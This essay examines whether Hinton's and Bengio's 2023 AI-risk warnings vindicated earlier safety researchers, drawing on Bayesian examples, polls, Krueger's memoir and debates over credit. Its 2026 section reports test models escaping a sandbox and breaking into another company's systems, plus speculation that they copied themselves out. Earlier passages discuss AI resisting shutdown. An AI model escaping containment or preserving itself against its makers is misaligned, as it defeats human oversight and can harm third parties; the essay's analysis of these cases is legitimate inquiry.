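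An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an eminent researcher has an 80% chance of being alarmed if the danger is serious and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each alarmed researcher multiplies the outsider's odds by four, and each unalarmed one divides them by four.

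| Researchers the outsider counts | Odds of serious danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Hinton | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Hinton and Bengio | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Hinton, Bengio and LeCun | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Sutton | 1 to 9 | 10% |

On these assumptions, whoever draws up the list decides the result.

The multiplication also assumes that the researchers reached their views independently, which is not entirely true of Hinton and Bengio. Bengio has called a book by Stuart Russell a turning point in his awareness of the risk, and Hinton commented on a draft of Bengio's essay about rogue AI. If Bengio had only repeated what others told him, he would add nothing to the calculation, and Hinton and LeCun would cancel each other out.

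Bengio knows the technology extremely well, and he examined the argument for AI risk and accepted it after years of not doing so. His acceptance is some evidence that the argument contains no obvious mistake, much as a referee's approval is for a scientific paper, but it doesn't add new evidence as a second experiment would. Hinton and Bengio were also both reacting to the sudden progress of chatbots, which everybody could see. An outsider who was already alarmed by GPT-4 and then gives full weight to Hinton's and Bengio's alarm counts some of the same evidence twice.

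### Asking for arguments, then citing experts

Before 2023, long-time safety researchers usually asked outsiders to judge their arguments rather than the standing of the people who rejected them. They had little choice, since most eminent AI researchers disagreed with them. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay in *New Scientist*, made the point on 20 April, eleven days before the news of Hinton's resignation. In its author's experience, AI researchers were "often ignorant of arguments for AI x-risk". If expertise in AI counted for little when most AI researchers were dismissive, it's hard to see why it should count for a great deal after two of them changed their minds.

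Part of this charge is easy to answer. LeCun had himself appealed to authority when he said that the frightened people rarely build AI models, so it was fair for jai to reply in kind. Alexander's 2015 list also shows that the switch was not sudden, because the community had been collecting famous names for years before May 2023. But it had been asking people to look at the arguments during those same years, so it was still inconsistent.

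Some writers cited eminent people while cautioning readers against relying on them. *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?*, part of a guide for newcomers, cites Russell, Hinton, Bengio and Bill Gates. It warns in a footnote that experts can be wrong and that deferring to them is no substitute for thinking about the issues. The warning is right, but newcomers who want to know whether serious people worry about AI may miss it in a footnote.

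Others treated the matter as nearly settled. Mowshowitz described the Statement's signatories as "what one could reasonably call 'everyone'". Commenters on his newsletter discussed what to call people who dismissed the danger, and one suggested "deniers", as with climate change. Another objected that climate scientists have trillions of measurements, while the case for AI risk rested on perhaps a hundred data points. The first commenter replied that the Statement claimed only that the risk deserved priority, and that anyone who knew the arguments and still disagreed was being irrational. The objector agreed with the Statement but still rejected the comparison. The objector had the better case, because people can endorse the same cautious sentence on very different amounts of evidence, and "denier" means someone who ignores a great deal of evidence.

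The best answer to the charge of inconsistency is that Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds, against their own interests. Long-held opinions are more common than conversions, and may reflect a person's temperament, training or employer rather than the facts. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and that a sceptical pioneer has a 20% chance of becoming alarmed if it is and a 2% chance if it isn't. One conversion multiplies the outsider's odds by ten, which raises the probability to 53%. A second pioneer who stays sceptical, as LeCun did, lowers it only to 48%, because he was likely to stay sceptical either way (80% if the danger is serious, 98% if it isn't). Safety researchers who had discounted the old dismissals could therefore give weight to the new alarm without contradicting themselves.

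Hinton's and Bengio's change of mind deserves more weight if they lost something by it. Bengio seems to have done so. He told the BBC that his direction and identity were no longer clear to him, and Fortune reported that he was questioning his life's work. Hinton, who was retiring anyway, had less to lose. Both gained a new kind of influence, and by November 2023 Bengio was chairing an international study of advanced AI. But this influence came after they changed their minds, so it can hardly explain why they did.

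Selection is a bigger problem, because in a field with hundreds of eminent people, a few will change their minds about something important every year, and safety researchers were bound to notice the ones who moved towards them. Hinton and Bengio partly escape this objection because they were already at the top of any list of the field's leaders. Their change of mind is reasonable grounds for taking the risk more seriously. But an outsider can't infer from it how likely the danger is, and has to read their arguments to find out why they changed their minds.

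### Do famous names persuade people?

The few measurements give little support to the idea that eminent names persuade the public. Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, ran one of the earliest in April 2023, just before Hinton resigned. For *AI x-risk in the news*, it recruited 350 American adults in seven groups of 50 and gave each group one article or video about AI risk. Before and after reading or watching it, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the probability of extinction and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

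Every item had some effect. By the measure based on the three named events, awareness rose in 52% of those who saw a piece from *The Economist* and 48% of those who saw a piece from CNN or CNBC, or Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. The figure for two Fox News items was around 30%. The Observatory mainly attributed the difference to lower trust in Fox, and added that well-known people or professors in some of the other items might have helped.

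A comparison within the study counts against that second idea. *Time* also ran an article by Barten and the computer science professor Yampolskiy, which raised the average estimate of extinction risk by about 4 percentage points. The article by Yudkowsky, who has no university post, raised it by 11. Trust in the magazine can't explain the gap, because both articles ran in *Time*, and academic rank would favor Barten and Yampolskiy's article. With 50 people in each group, the gap might be due to chance.

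The Observatory also recorded how many participants named AI before they had seen anything: 6.9% in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. It thought news about ChatGPT might explain the rise. A follow-up, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, reported 15% in April 2024 and 24% in a later survey of 300 people. Awareness rose by more than 5 points in the four months to April 2023, but by only about 3 in the following year, which included Hinton's resignation, Bengio's essay and the Statement. That is not what one would expect if eminent scientists had driven the increase. But with samples of a few hundred people, when the measured rise is 3 points, the true rise could be zero or as much as 8 points. The follow-up also called its method rough and noted that some participants contradicted themselves.

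The research group AI Impacts came closer to testing the argument from authority in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. It polled about 570 people over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. In that round, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates, behind even a control text that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

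The low expert estimate given to participants may explain this result, which otherwise seems to count against citing Hinton. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but their own estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. As readers of the poll pointed out, anyone who deferred to experts should then have lowered their estimate. One of those readers wanted to repeat the test with named people such as Hinton and Bengio, whose estimates are higher, and with LeCun as a comparison. AI Impacts itself called the poll small and scrappy.

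*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested different messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme. The paper judged that the Statement had won more public and media attention than any other effort of its kind, but reported little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had mobilised the public.

There is even less evidence about other researchers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Studying the arguments may make people worried, or perhaps only people who are already worried study them. If studying causes the worry, a reading list would persuade more researchers than a list of signatories. Hinton's name hasn't settled the question among experts. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues answered the title question of *Does AI pose an existential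 risk?*, an article that opened with Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, and three of the five experts said no.

### Did the campaign speed AI up?

Eminent names might also persuade the wrong people, or persuade them of the wrong thing. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that two decades of warnings about AI had hastened its development. His main charge is that spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful gives ambitious people a reason to build it. Endorsements are a small part of his account. He writes that the movement grew in influence while "collecting legible endorsements from authoritative scientists" such as Stephen Hawking and Hinton.

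By Landau-Taylor's account, Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and Jaan Tallinn was another early investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor says he raised the danger with two rationalist leaders in 2013, including the head of MIRI, and that both thought it entirely plausible but gave no argument that the benefits would be greater. He expected governments to react as the entrepreneurs had, and thought the US government would develop AI for military purposes once it was convinced that AI was too powerful to leave to private companies.

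Hinton's and Bengio's 2023 warnings can't have caused any of this, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already existed, but the essay's argument applies to them by analogy. When a Turing laureate tells a government that machines may soon outsmart people, he is also telling it that such machines are worth having, and the government is more likely to believe him than a blogger. Landau-Taylor also complained that the movement's forecasts rest on the intuitions of "those technologists and scholars who happen to agree with them", a description that fits the LessWrong list.

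The essay got a mixed reception. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that there could be a single safety plan to fail, or that one would be desirable, since more and more people were noticing AI's progress and would naturally react in different ways. Another pointed out that Landau-Taylor wasn't really an outsider, because he had long moved in circles close to the rationalist community. A commenter on the EA Forum accepted part of the essay's history and blamed poor decisions by safety leaders, such as the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as head of OpenAI in 2023. But the commenter defended slowing AI down, arguing that if AI is dangerous, it will probably do limited damage before it does anything worse, and slower progress would give people more time to respond to the warning signs. By that reasoning, a warning from Hinton that made governments more interested in AI could still be worthwhile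 if it also made them more careful.

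## Whether the warnings proved the early researchers right

Some long-time safety researchers felt that Hinton and Bengio had proved them right. That could mean that people now believed them, that they had reasoned well from what anyone could know at the time, or that AI really is as dangerous as they had said. The 2023 warnings certainly made more people believe them. That alone doesn't show that they had reasoned well, because people sometimes believe bad arguments, and even if they had, the danger they predicted might never arrive.

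In 2019, OpenAI worried that its language model GPT-2 might be dangerous. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, represented Google in the discussions and argued that the caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed nobody, but in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* Carlini says he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to do damage. He now thinks the people who worried about what later models might do had the better case.

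### Krueger's decade of argument

David Krueger's memoir is the fullest account of what it was like before people believed the warnings. In the summer of 2009, as an undergraduate researcher in neuroscience, he heard a five-minute talk on neural networks that ended with the accepted view that they didn't work. In late 2012, when he was close to giving up on a career in music, he watched Hinton's online lectures and saw that neural networks could work. One wrote rambling text, one character at a time, and made up plausible new words. Krueger had assumed that human-level AI was probably a century away, but now he thought it might take a couple of decades. That afternoon he decided to join a deep learning group, largely because he feared that the technology could lead to human extinction.

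Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013 and said little about this at first. The subject became hard to avoid after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the next year. Newspapers gave simplified accounts of the book, and nearly all the AI researchers Krueger knew were annoyed by what they took to be ignorant speculation. He recalls Bengio saying that people "read too much science fiction". Bengio also went on Radio Canada to play down the worry, then sent his research group's mailing list the broadcast and an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first open letter.

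Krueger replied at once with the email he later reprinted in the memoir. He pointed out that the article omitted some of the darker passages in the institute's research agenda. One contained the familiar point about instrumental goals and a warning that a system might resist being switched off or changed. But he added in a footnote that nobody had proved AI would seek power by default, and he called it an open problem whether engineers could build goal-directed systems that didn't. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

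Krueger and Bengio also argued in person. Krueger most vividly remembers Bengio objecting that whales have bigger brains than humans and aren't superintelligent. This shows that size alone doesn't make a brain intelligent, but it has no bearing on whether engineers could find out what does. Krueger says the arguments against worrying were poor then and still are. But he reprints only his own first email, so Bengio may have made better arguments in his eleven replies. When the master's student questioned him in 2014, Bengio gave a reasonable answer after his joke about journalists.

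Krueger was excited when Stuart Russell began to speak out in 2013, since nobody could call the co-author of the standard AI textbook an outsider. But Krueger's colleagues dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI") researcher, meaning that he worked on methods that machine learning had replaced. That objection did not apply to Hinton and Bengio, which is part of why their agreement mattered so much more to people in the field.

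By about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. Bengio now thought that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably think about it, but that other problems were more pressing. Andrew Ng, another leading figure in deep learning, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and start describing their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a cult member whose beliefs it would be impolite to discuss. More than once he thought the subject was about to become mainstream, and was disappointed.

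Krueger gave the Canadian parliamentary committee a harsher account. He said that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field, that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it, and that this had delayed public discussion by years. A 66-reply thread on a laboratory mailing list is hard to reconcile with a taboo, and in the email itself Krueger wrote that the study of AI risk was quickly becoming "a reputable scientific field". Perhaps a professor's own students could argue about it freely while people looking for jobs elsewhere could not. The subject was still open to ridicule in April 2023, when Krueger began *Facing AI extinction* by describing how the White House press secretary laughed at a question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth.

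The Statement on AI Risk came out six weeks later. Krueger writes that his decade of arguing ended with the world's leading experts signing a statement he had initiated, "validating my concerns about human extinction". The experts validated his concerns in the sense that they now shared at least some of them.

The memoir also contains some evidence that Krueger had reasoned well. In his 2023 essay on rogue AI, Bengio wrote that gaining control of its surroundings is a subgoal that "naturally arises" for a system with almost any goal. This is nearly the same argument as in the passage Krueger had shown him about eight years earlier. If the argument was good in 2023, it was already good in 2015, and Bengio's group could have examined it then. The similarity doesn't show that the conclusion was true or that the danger was close.

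### Alexander's list of achievements

Scott Alexander, who had started to feel relieved before Hinton resigned, was good-humoured about the new believers. In his May 2023 links post on Astral Codex Ten, he noted that a computer security expert, a philosopher and a former US assistant secretary of defense had signed the Statement alongside "the usual suspects". He was also pleased that Yudkowsky had signed it after refusing to sign the pause letter over disagreements with its details.

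Alexander didn't ask anyone to apologise over AI, although elsewhere in the same post he complained that people he thought had been wrong in an unrelated dispute about sexism in university science would never apologise, and admitted he was bitter. On AI, he came closest to claiming vindication when he linked to an essay by Jacob Buckman, who had written that nobody was close to creating self-improving AI. Alexander answered that five years earlier nobody had been "close" to creating GPT-4 either. His argument was that people are bad at judging how close such advances are, which doesn't depend on Hinton's warning.

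Alexander claimed much more that November in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). The movement was unpopular because of its links to the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and to the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive. He answered with a list of its accomplishments, starting with about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. In the AI section, he wrote that the movement had founded the field of AI safety and "incubated it from nothing" until Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others endorsed it. He also listed "Won the PR war", citing a poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority.

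Both achievements involve getting people to believe something, which is worthwhile if the belief is true, as Alexander thought it was. He wrote that he believed in a serious risk of extinction "just like Geoff Hinton", Bill Gates and others. The comparison shows that respected people share his view, but it doesn't give readers a new reason to agree.

Under the link that Pablo (2023) posted on the EA Forum, a user called elifland accepted that the movement had done some really good things but said the essay didn't show that the movement's overall effect was positive. Surveys suggested that most of the movement's committed members considered global catastrophes and the long-term future the most important causes, so by their own priorities, its effect on AI could easily outweigh the good done by malaria nets. Alexander later admitted a mistake, and elifland said this addressed some of the criticism.

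In the same list, Alexander also credited the movement with developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which he called the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT, and with helping to found Anthropic. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT began a dangerous race could count both among the movement's worst mistakes.

### Matthews's apology and the reply to it

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, dismissed the early researchers in Vox in 2015. He had gone to an effective altruism conference expecting to hear about malaria nets and cage-free eggs, but most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. He wrote that a movement able to help the world's poorest people was getting distracted by a technology that didn't exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

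Matthews says the people he met were right to think that AI might improve quickly and transform society, and that preparing for this could be one of the most important things to do with a career. He doesn't say that they had correctly estimated the danger, and he points out that they disagreed about it then and still do. His examples are Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. Matthews writes that they bet their careers and won. He also admits that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to, and the ones he does remember are probably those who became important.

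The most useful part of the essay is Matthews's explanation of his mistake. In 2015 he assumed that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it, as climate scientists did, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. In May 2023 mainstream computer scientists did issue such a statement. Matthews never mentions the Statement, Hinton or Bengio, though he could have written that the early researchers had now passed his test. He abandons the test because he now thinks mainstream institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had assumed, or less interested in trying.

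Matthews therefore rests his case on what happened to the technology and on the early researchers' forecasts. He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 were very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much the companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner had forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual figure was on course for $650 to $700 billion. The record is good, and the errors are on the cautious side. But these forecasts are about AI's abilities and the money involved, and someone could have made all of them while believing that AI would stay under control.

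Matthews is still extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses them. He also cites the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists whose similar speculation went badly wrong. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he has some reason to think well of its grantees, though few people enjoy admitting in public that they got something this wrong.

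henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, agreed that Matthews had been wrong in 2015, and thought the early researchers might have done less harm if they had been wrong too. Landau-Taylor had blamed the movement for advertising superintelligence to ambitious people. henryaj, who joined effective altruism around 2013, blamed the engineering that some of its members went on to do.

The first example is RLHF. After its initial training, a language model only continues a text plausibly. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer, which turns it into a helpful assistant. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent the method as a way to align AI, and it made chatbots into a product. The second example is scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. According to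 henryaj, a small group of effective altruists worked these out early, and nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run without them. The essay quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who reported that Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for one language model, while many of his OpenAI colleagues doubted it would work.

henryaj compares this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a chain reaction could produce a bomb, kept quiet about it and urged other scientists to do the same. Szilard pressed the US government to build one only when Germany seemed to be doing so. The AI researchers, in henryaj's view, skipped the years of secrecy and began the race before they had a rival. The essay concedes that all this might have happened without them. Hao's account suggests that OpenAI, at least, would have moved more slowly,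 though other companies might not have been far behind.

The charge that early safety researchers helped advance AI doesn't count against their claim to have been right about the danger, because advancing AI was a mistake only if AI is dangerous. But it does change how the events of 2023 look. Bengio said that the speed of recent progress had changed his mind, and the most discussed progress at the time was ChatGPT and GPT-4. If RLHF and scaling laws made those systems possible, then safety researchers won their most famous converts partly by helping to build the systems that alarmed them.

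### What the pioneers' agreement can confirm

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Rutger Bregman (2026) makes the boldest claim that the early researchers were right. He asks readers to imagine two groups of experts, one that makes reasonable statements but has been wrong for over a decade, and another that makes statements that sound insane but has been right again and again. He used to listen to the first group and thought young researchers who devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI were wasting their talent.

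His reasonable-sounding group consists of people who call AI a con, a bubble or "spicy autocomplete". But the early researchers also had opponents who expected AI to become very powerful and thought it would be fine. One of them is LeCun, who expects a new era of prosperity, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* (2025). A decade of rapid progress refutes the people who said there would be none, but it doesn't refute LeCun, who was hoping for it.

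The same article compares AI with nuclear fission. Physicists concluded within months of fission's discovery that it could be used to make a bomb, whereas experts on AI still disagree after a decade of debate. The physicists could measure what happened when a nucleus split, and calculate from there. Nobody can yet measure or calculate the chance that a superintelligent system escapes control, and Hinton and Bengio did not claim to. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that experts who share a belief and the usual human biases are a poor substitute for evidence, however many of them there are. This is a fair objection, given that nobody has measured the risk.

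Hinton and Bengio seem to have changed their minds mainly about how much time there was. By Krueger's account, Bengio had accepted years earlier that the concern was valid but thought it could wait. Hinton had thought there were decades to spare. Krueger, whose own arguments may have influenced Bengio, writes that the next big change after 2016 "wouldn't be a cultural shift, but a technological one", because large language models finally showed the field that the problems were real.

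If rapid progress in AI was what alarmed Hinton and Bengio, they were responding to the machines more than to twenty years of essays about them. Defenders of the early researchers can reply that progress frightens only people who already think a very capable machine might be hard to control. LeCun, for example, watched the same progress and wasn't frightened. To get from "this is happening fast" to "this could kill us", Hinton and Bengio needed some version of the early researchers' argument, whether they took it from Bostrom or worked it out for themselves.

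Some of the early researchers had also been more accurate about when advanced AI would arrive. In 2012, Hinton's lectures led Krueger to cut his estimate from a century to a couple of decades, a conclusion that Hinton himself apparently hadn't drawn. But greater accuracy can't be credited to the group as a whole. Yudkowsky's institute set out in 2000 to build a self-improving AI itself, which suggests that its founders expected one rather sooner than it came.

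### Machines the theory didn't expect

Much of the early theory concerned a machine that its makers would keep in a "box", cut off from the world, while it tried to trick them into letting it out. People also worried that a system designed only to answer questions might, without anyone intending it, become an agent, something that pursues goals by itself.

*Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, another EA Forum post, revisits these ideas. It says that AI would not stay in a box, because nobody had tried to put it in one, and that it would not become an agent by accident, because people would make it one first. It adds that if AI destroyed the world, this was as likely to be because a human had told it to as because of a goal it had developed for itself.

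This is a problem for only some early researchers. Those who had worked mostly on confining AI and on agents that emerge by accident had prepared for the wrong situation. But Krueger had worried more about recklessness and competition, and that concern has held up well. He told the Canadian committee that AI companies have since become so powerful that they are harder to regulate. He has also founded a nonprofit, Evitable, and argued on the podcast For Humanity that research alone won't be enough.

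Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who has read LessWrong for years without quite joining in, thinks the early theories only partly match the AI that was actually built. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (September 2026), he wrote that the behaviour of AI agents seems to vindicate many worries that once sounded like science fiction. But today's models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, are much more human-like than the alien minds in the old scenarios. He still finds extinction "too silly to credit", and says that when a strong intuition conflicts with a convincing argument, he goes with the intuition. Matthews did almost exactly this in 2015 and now regrets it. But Goedecke insists that people who wrote about these worries two decades ago, long before there were AI companies to promote, have earned the right to be treated as sincere.

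### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, or "box", and broken into another company's systems. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real-world case of a loss of control, though the immediate harm was limited.

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing organisation Palisade Research, said in ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) that a model's pursuit of freedom was almost predictable by now, because freedom helps it pursue its other goals. His reasoning is nearly identical to Omohundro's 2008 argument, which implied that a capable system would treat its makers' restrictions as obstacles. A capable system has since done so, which is better evidence that the early researchers had reasoned well than anything Hinton or Bengio said in 2023.

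Other events of that summer fit the theory less neatly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, describes groups of AI agents that debated, chose leaders, looked into their own mortality and sacrificed themselves. The old argument can still explain the self-sacrifice. It holds that a system tries to survive only because survival usually helps it reach its goal, so it should give itself up when that helps more.

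Cal Newport, a computer scientist and a sceptic about superintelligence, accepted that the July incident was serious and blamed OpenAI's negligence. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he expects more incidents like it, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Some invented numbers show how far the incident can settle the disagreement between Newport and the early researchers. Suppose that someone who fears extinction would have given an 80% chance to an incident like this by 2026, and that someone with Newport's view would have given 60%. A reader who was choosing between these two views, and gave the fearful one a 10% chance before the incident, would raise that to only 13% afterwards. If the rival view were instead that AI would never work around its makers' restrictions, and someone who held it would have given the incident a 5% chance, the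 same reader would move from 10% to 64%. The early researchers can fairly say that events have counted against the people who laughed at them, but they can't say this about a sceptic who expected trouble and thinks it will stay manageable.

Even so, the incident strongly affected some people. The EA Forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had read LessWrong for years and found Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for despair intellectually convincing, but hadn't felt that the risk was real or done much about it until the incident. If a sympathetic reader needed to see an incident before the risk felt real, it is less surprising that Hinton and Bengio needed to see GPT-4.

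Krueger treated the matter as still open after the incident. In comments on LessWrong, he asked whether the models might also have copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. When others thought this unlikely, he answered that the company should have to show to a very high level of confidence that it hadn't happened, however unlikely it seemed. The same reasoning applies to the warnings as a whole. Most early researchers said that the risk was too large to ignore, which can be true even if the worst never happens.

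Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their book that superhuman AI would kill everybody, in which case nobody would be left to admit that they had been right. They marked the book's first anniversary by giving away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

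## Who deserves credit for the ideas and for the pioneers' change of mind

The Toronto Life profile *Rage Against the Machine* acknowledged that Hinton "wasn't the first person to prophesy an AI apocalypse". It gave Elon Musk as an earlier example, adding that he "says a lot of nutty stuff". But Musk took up the subject well after the long-time safety researchers did, and in 2014 he was recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers.

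People can deserve credit for the warnings by having the ideas first, working on them for years without reward, persuading Hinton and Bengio, or getting the public to listen. Few people have a claim to all four. I. J. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1965 but didn't make them his life's work. Krueger argued about the danger for a decade but doesn't claim to have invented the argument. Hinton got more people to listen than almost anyone, but he says he was slow to see the risk.

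### What Bengio says changed his mind

Bengio gave his fullest account of his change of mind in the summer of 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He was partly correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. Mowshowitz had held that remark against him, but Bengio wrote that he never made it.

Bengio read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. He followed its argument that an AI might not do what people intend, but he didn't take in what it meant for his own career. He still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably work quite differently from the systems in his laboratory, so designing safety measures in advance seemed hard. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he carried on with his own research.

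When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4 then did better at what he calls system 2 abilities, or slow, deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his papers that neural networks still lacked some ingredients for this, and he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply them. Yet OpenAI had probably changed nothing fundamental, only used more computing power and more or better data. If scale had achieved that much, human-level AI might be close. He cut his estimate of when it would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

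He gave a shorter version that autumn to the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. He said that five or ten years earlier he might have answered the worry with "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want", but he learned from Russell's book that this was harder than it sounded. Once he also believed there was little time, the conclusion followed like "one plus one equals two".

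By April 2025, Bengio was explaining his change of mind differently. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he said he had already known some of the safety arguments from books and conversations, but didn't take them seriously until he thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He attributed his change of direction to "love, not fear".

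Bengio's accounts are compatible if ChatGPT changed what he believed and his family made him act on it. He also mentioned his grandchild in 2023, but as one part of a longer explanation about computing power and system 2. The 2023 account is probably more reliable about what he believed and when, because he wrote it within months of the events. In every account, he had heard the safety researchers' argument several years before it alarmed him.

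### Krueger's share

A LessWrong reader commenting on Bengio's essay on rogue AI pointed out that Krueger was named in the acknowledgements. Another replied that Krueger, as a doctoral student, had often discussed alignment with Bengio and "gets a lot of credit" for Bengio's concern.

Bengio told Lovely that Krueger had been very concerned about these questions as a student, but that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention to this". He added that, like many people, he hadn't wanted to look in uncomfortable places. He also said that he supervised Krueger's master's degree and a colleague, Aaron Courville, supervised the PhD. Bengio and Krueger could still have talked often, since they were at the same institute.

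Bengio thanked eleven people for feedback on the essay about rogue AI, listing Hinton first and Krueger fourth. Krueger was also one of fifteen people he thanked in the later essay about his change of mind. These acknowledgements show that Bengio wanted Krueger's opinion once he was worried, but not that Krueger had made him worried.

In the first part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger takes credit for initiating the Statement on AI Risk, but not for changing Bengio's mind. He partly credits Bostrom for the early debates. In his view, other AI researchers would happily have dismissed the danger without discussing it, and engaged only because the publicity around *Superintelligence* made them feel they had to defend themselves. By that account, the simplified newspaper stories that so annoyed the Montreal researchers did some good.

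How much credit Krueger deserves depends partly on how one divides credit among joint causes. Suppose, to simplify, that Bengio needed both an explanation of why a smarter machine would be hard to control and evidence that such a machine was near before he would be alarmed. Suppose also that either Krueger or Russell could have supplied the explanation, but only progress in AI could supply the evidence.

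One way to assign credit is to ask what would have happened without each cause. Bengio would still have read Russell if he had not heard Krueger, and vice versa, so this test gives neither man any credit, although Bengio would not have been alarmed without at least one of them. Game theorists avoid this result with the Shapley value. They go through every order in which the causes could arrive, give the credit each time to the cause that completes a set sufficient to alarm Bengio, and take the average. The three causes here are AI progress, Krueger and Russell, which can arrive in six orders. Krueger completes the set only when AI progress comes first, he comes second and Russell comes last, so he gets one sixth of the credit.

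| Cause | Would removing it alone have left Bengio unalarmed? | Share of credit by the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Yes | 4/6 |
| Russell's book | No | 1/6 |
| Krueger's arguments | No | 1/6 |

The real history was surely messier than this example. Krueger's share of the credit should be smaller if Bengio ignored most of what he said, and larger if years of arguing with him made Russell's book easier for Bengio to accept. But the example shows why Bengio might honestly remember ChatGPT as what changed his mind even if the arguments were necessary, since ChatGPT came last and people tend to remember whatever finally convinced them. "A lot of credit" still seems generous to Krueger, because Bengio remembers hardly listening to him.

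Some of Russell's share of the credit belongs to Omohundro and Bostrom, because *Human Compatible* draws on their work. Bengio may have been influenced considerably by writers whose work he first encountered in Russell's summary.

### Hinton's own route

By Hinton's account, his change of mind owed little to anyone's book. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports the explanation Hinton gave at a conference two days after the *New York Times* interview. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but GPT-4 seemed to know about a thousand times as much as any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain. He had also realised that digital systems have an advantage in sharing what they learn.

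Many copies of one model can run on different machines and study different material. Because the copies are identical, they can share what they learn directly by exchanging changes to their connection strengths. People can't do this, since no two brains have the same wiring. A physicist teaching quantum mechanics has to put it into sentences, and the listener's brain has to adjust its own connections in response. Bengio, who adopted this argument from Hinton, put the capacity of human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out the connection strengths of a network with a trillion connections, at 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years. Two computers with a fast link could transfer them within an hour.

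Two years later Hinton gave the same explanation on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. In the transcript, The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he says that ChatGPT changed the general population's mind, but that he changed his own because he realised how far superior digital intelligence could be. The two accounts agree, which is a good reason to believe them.

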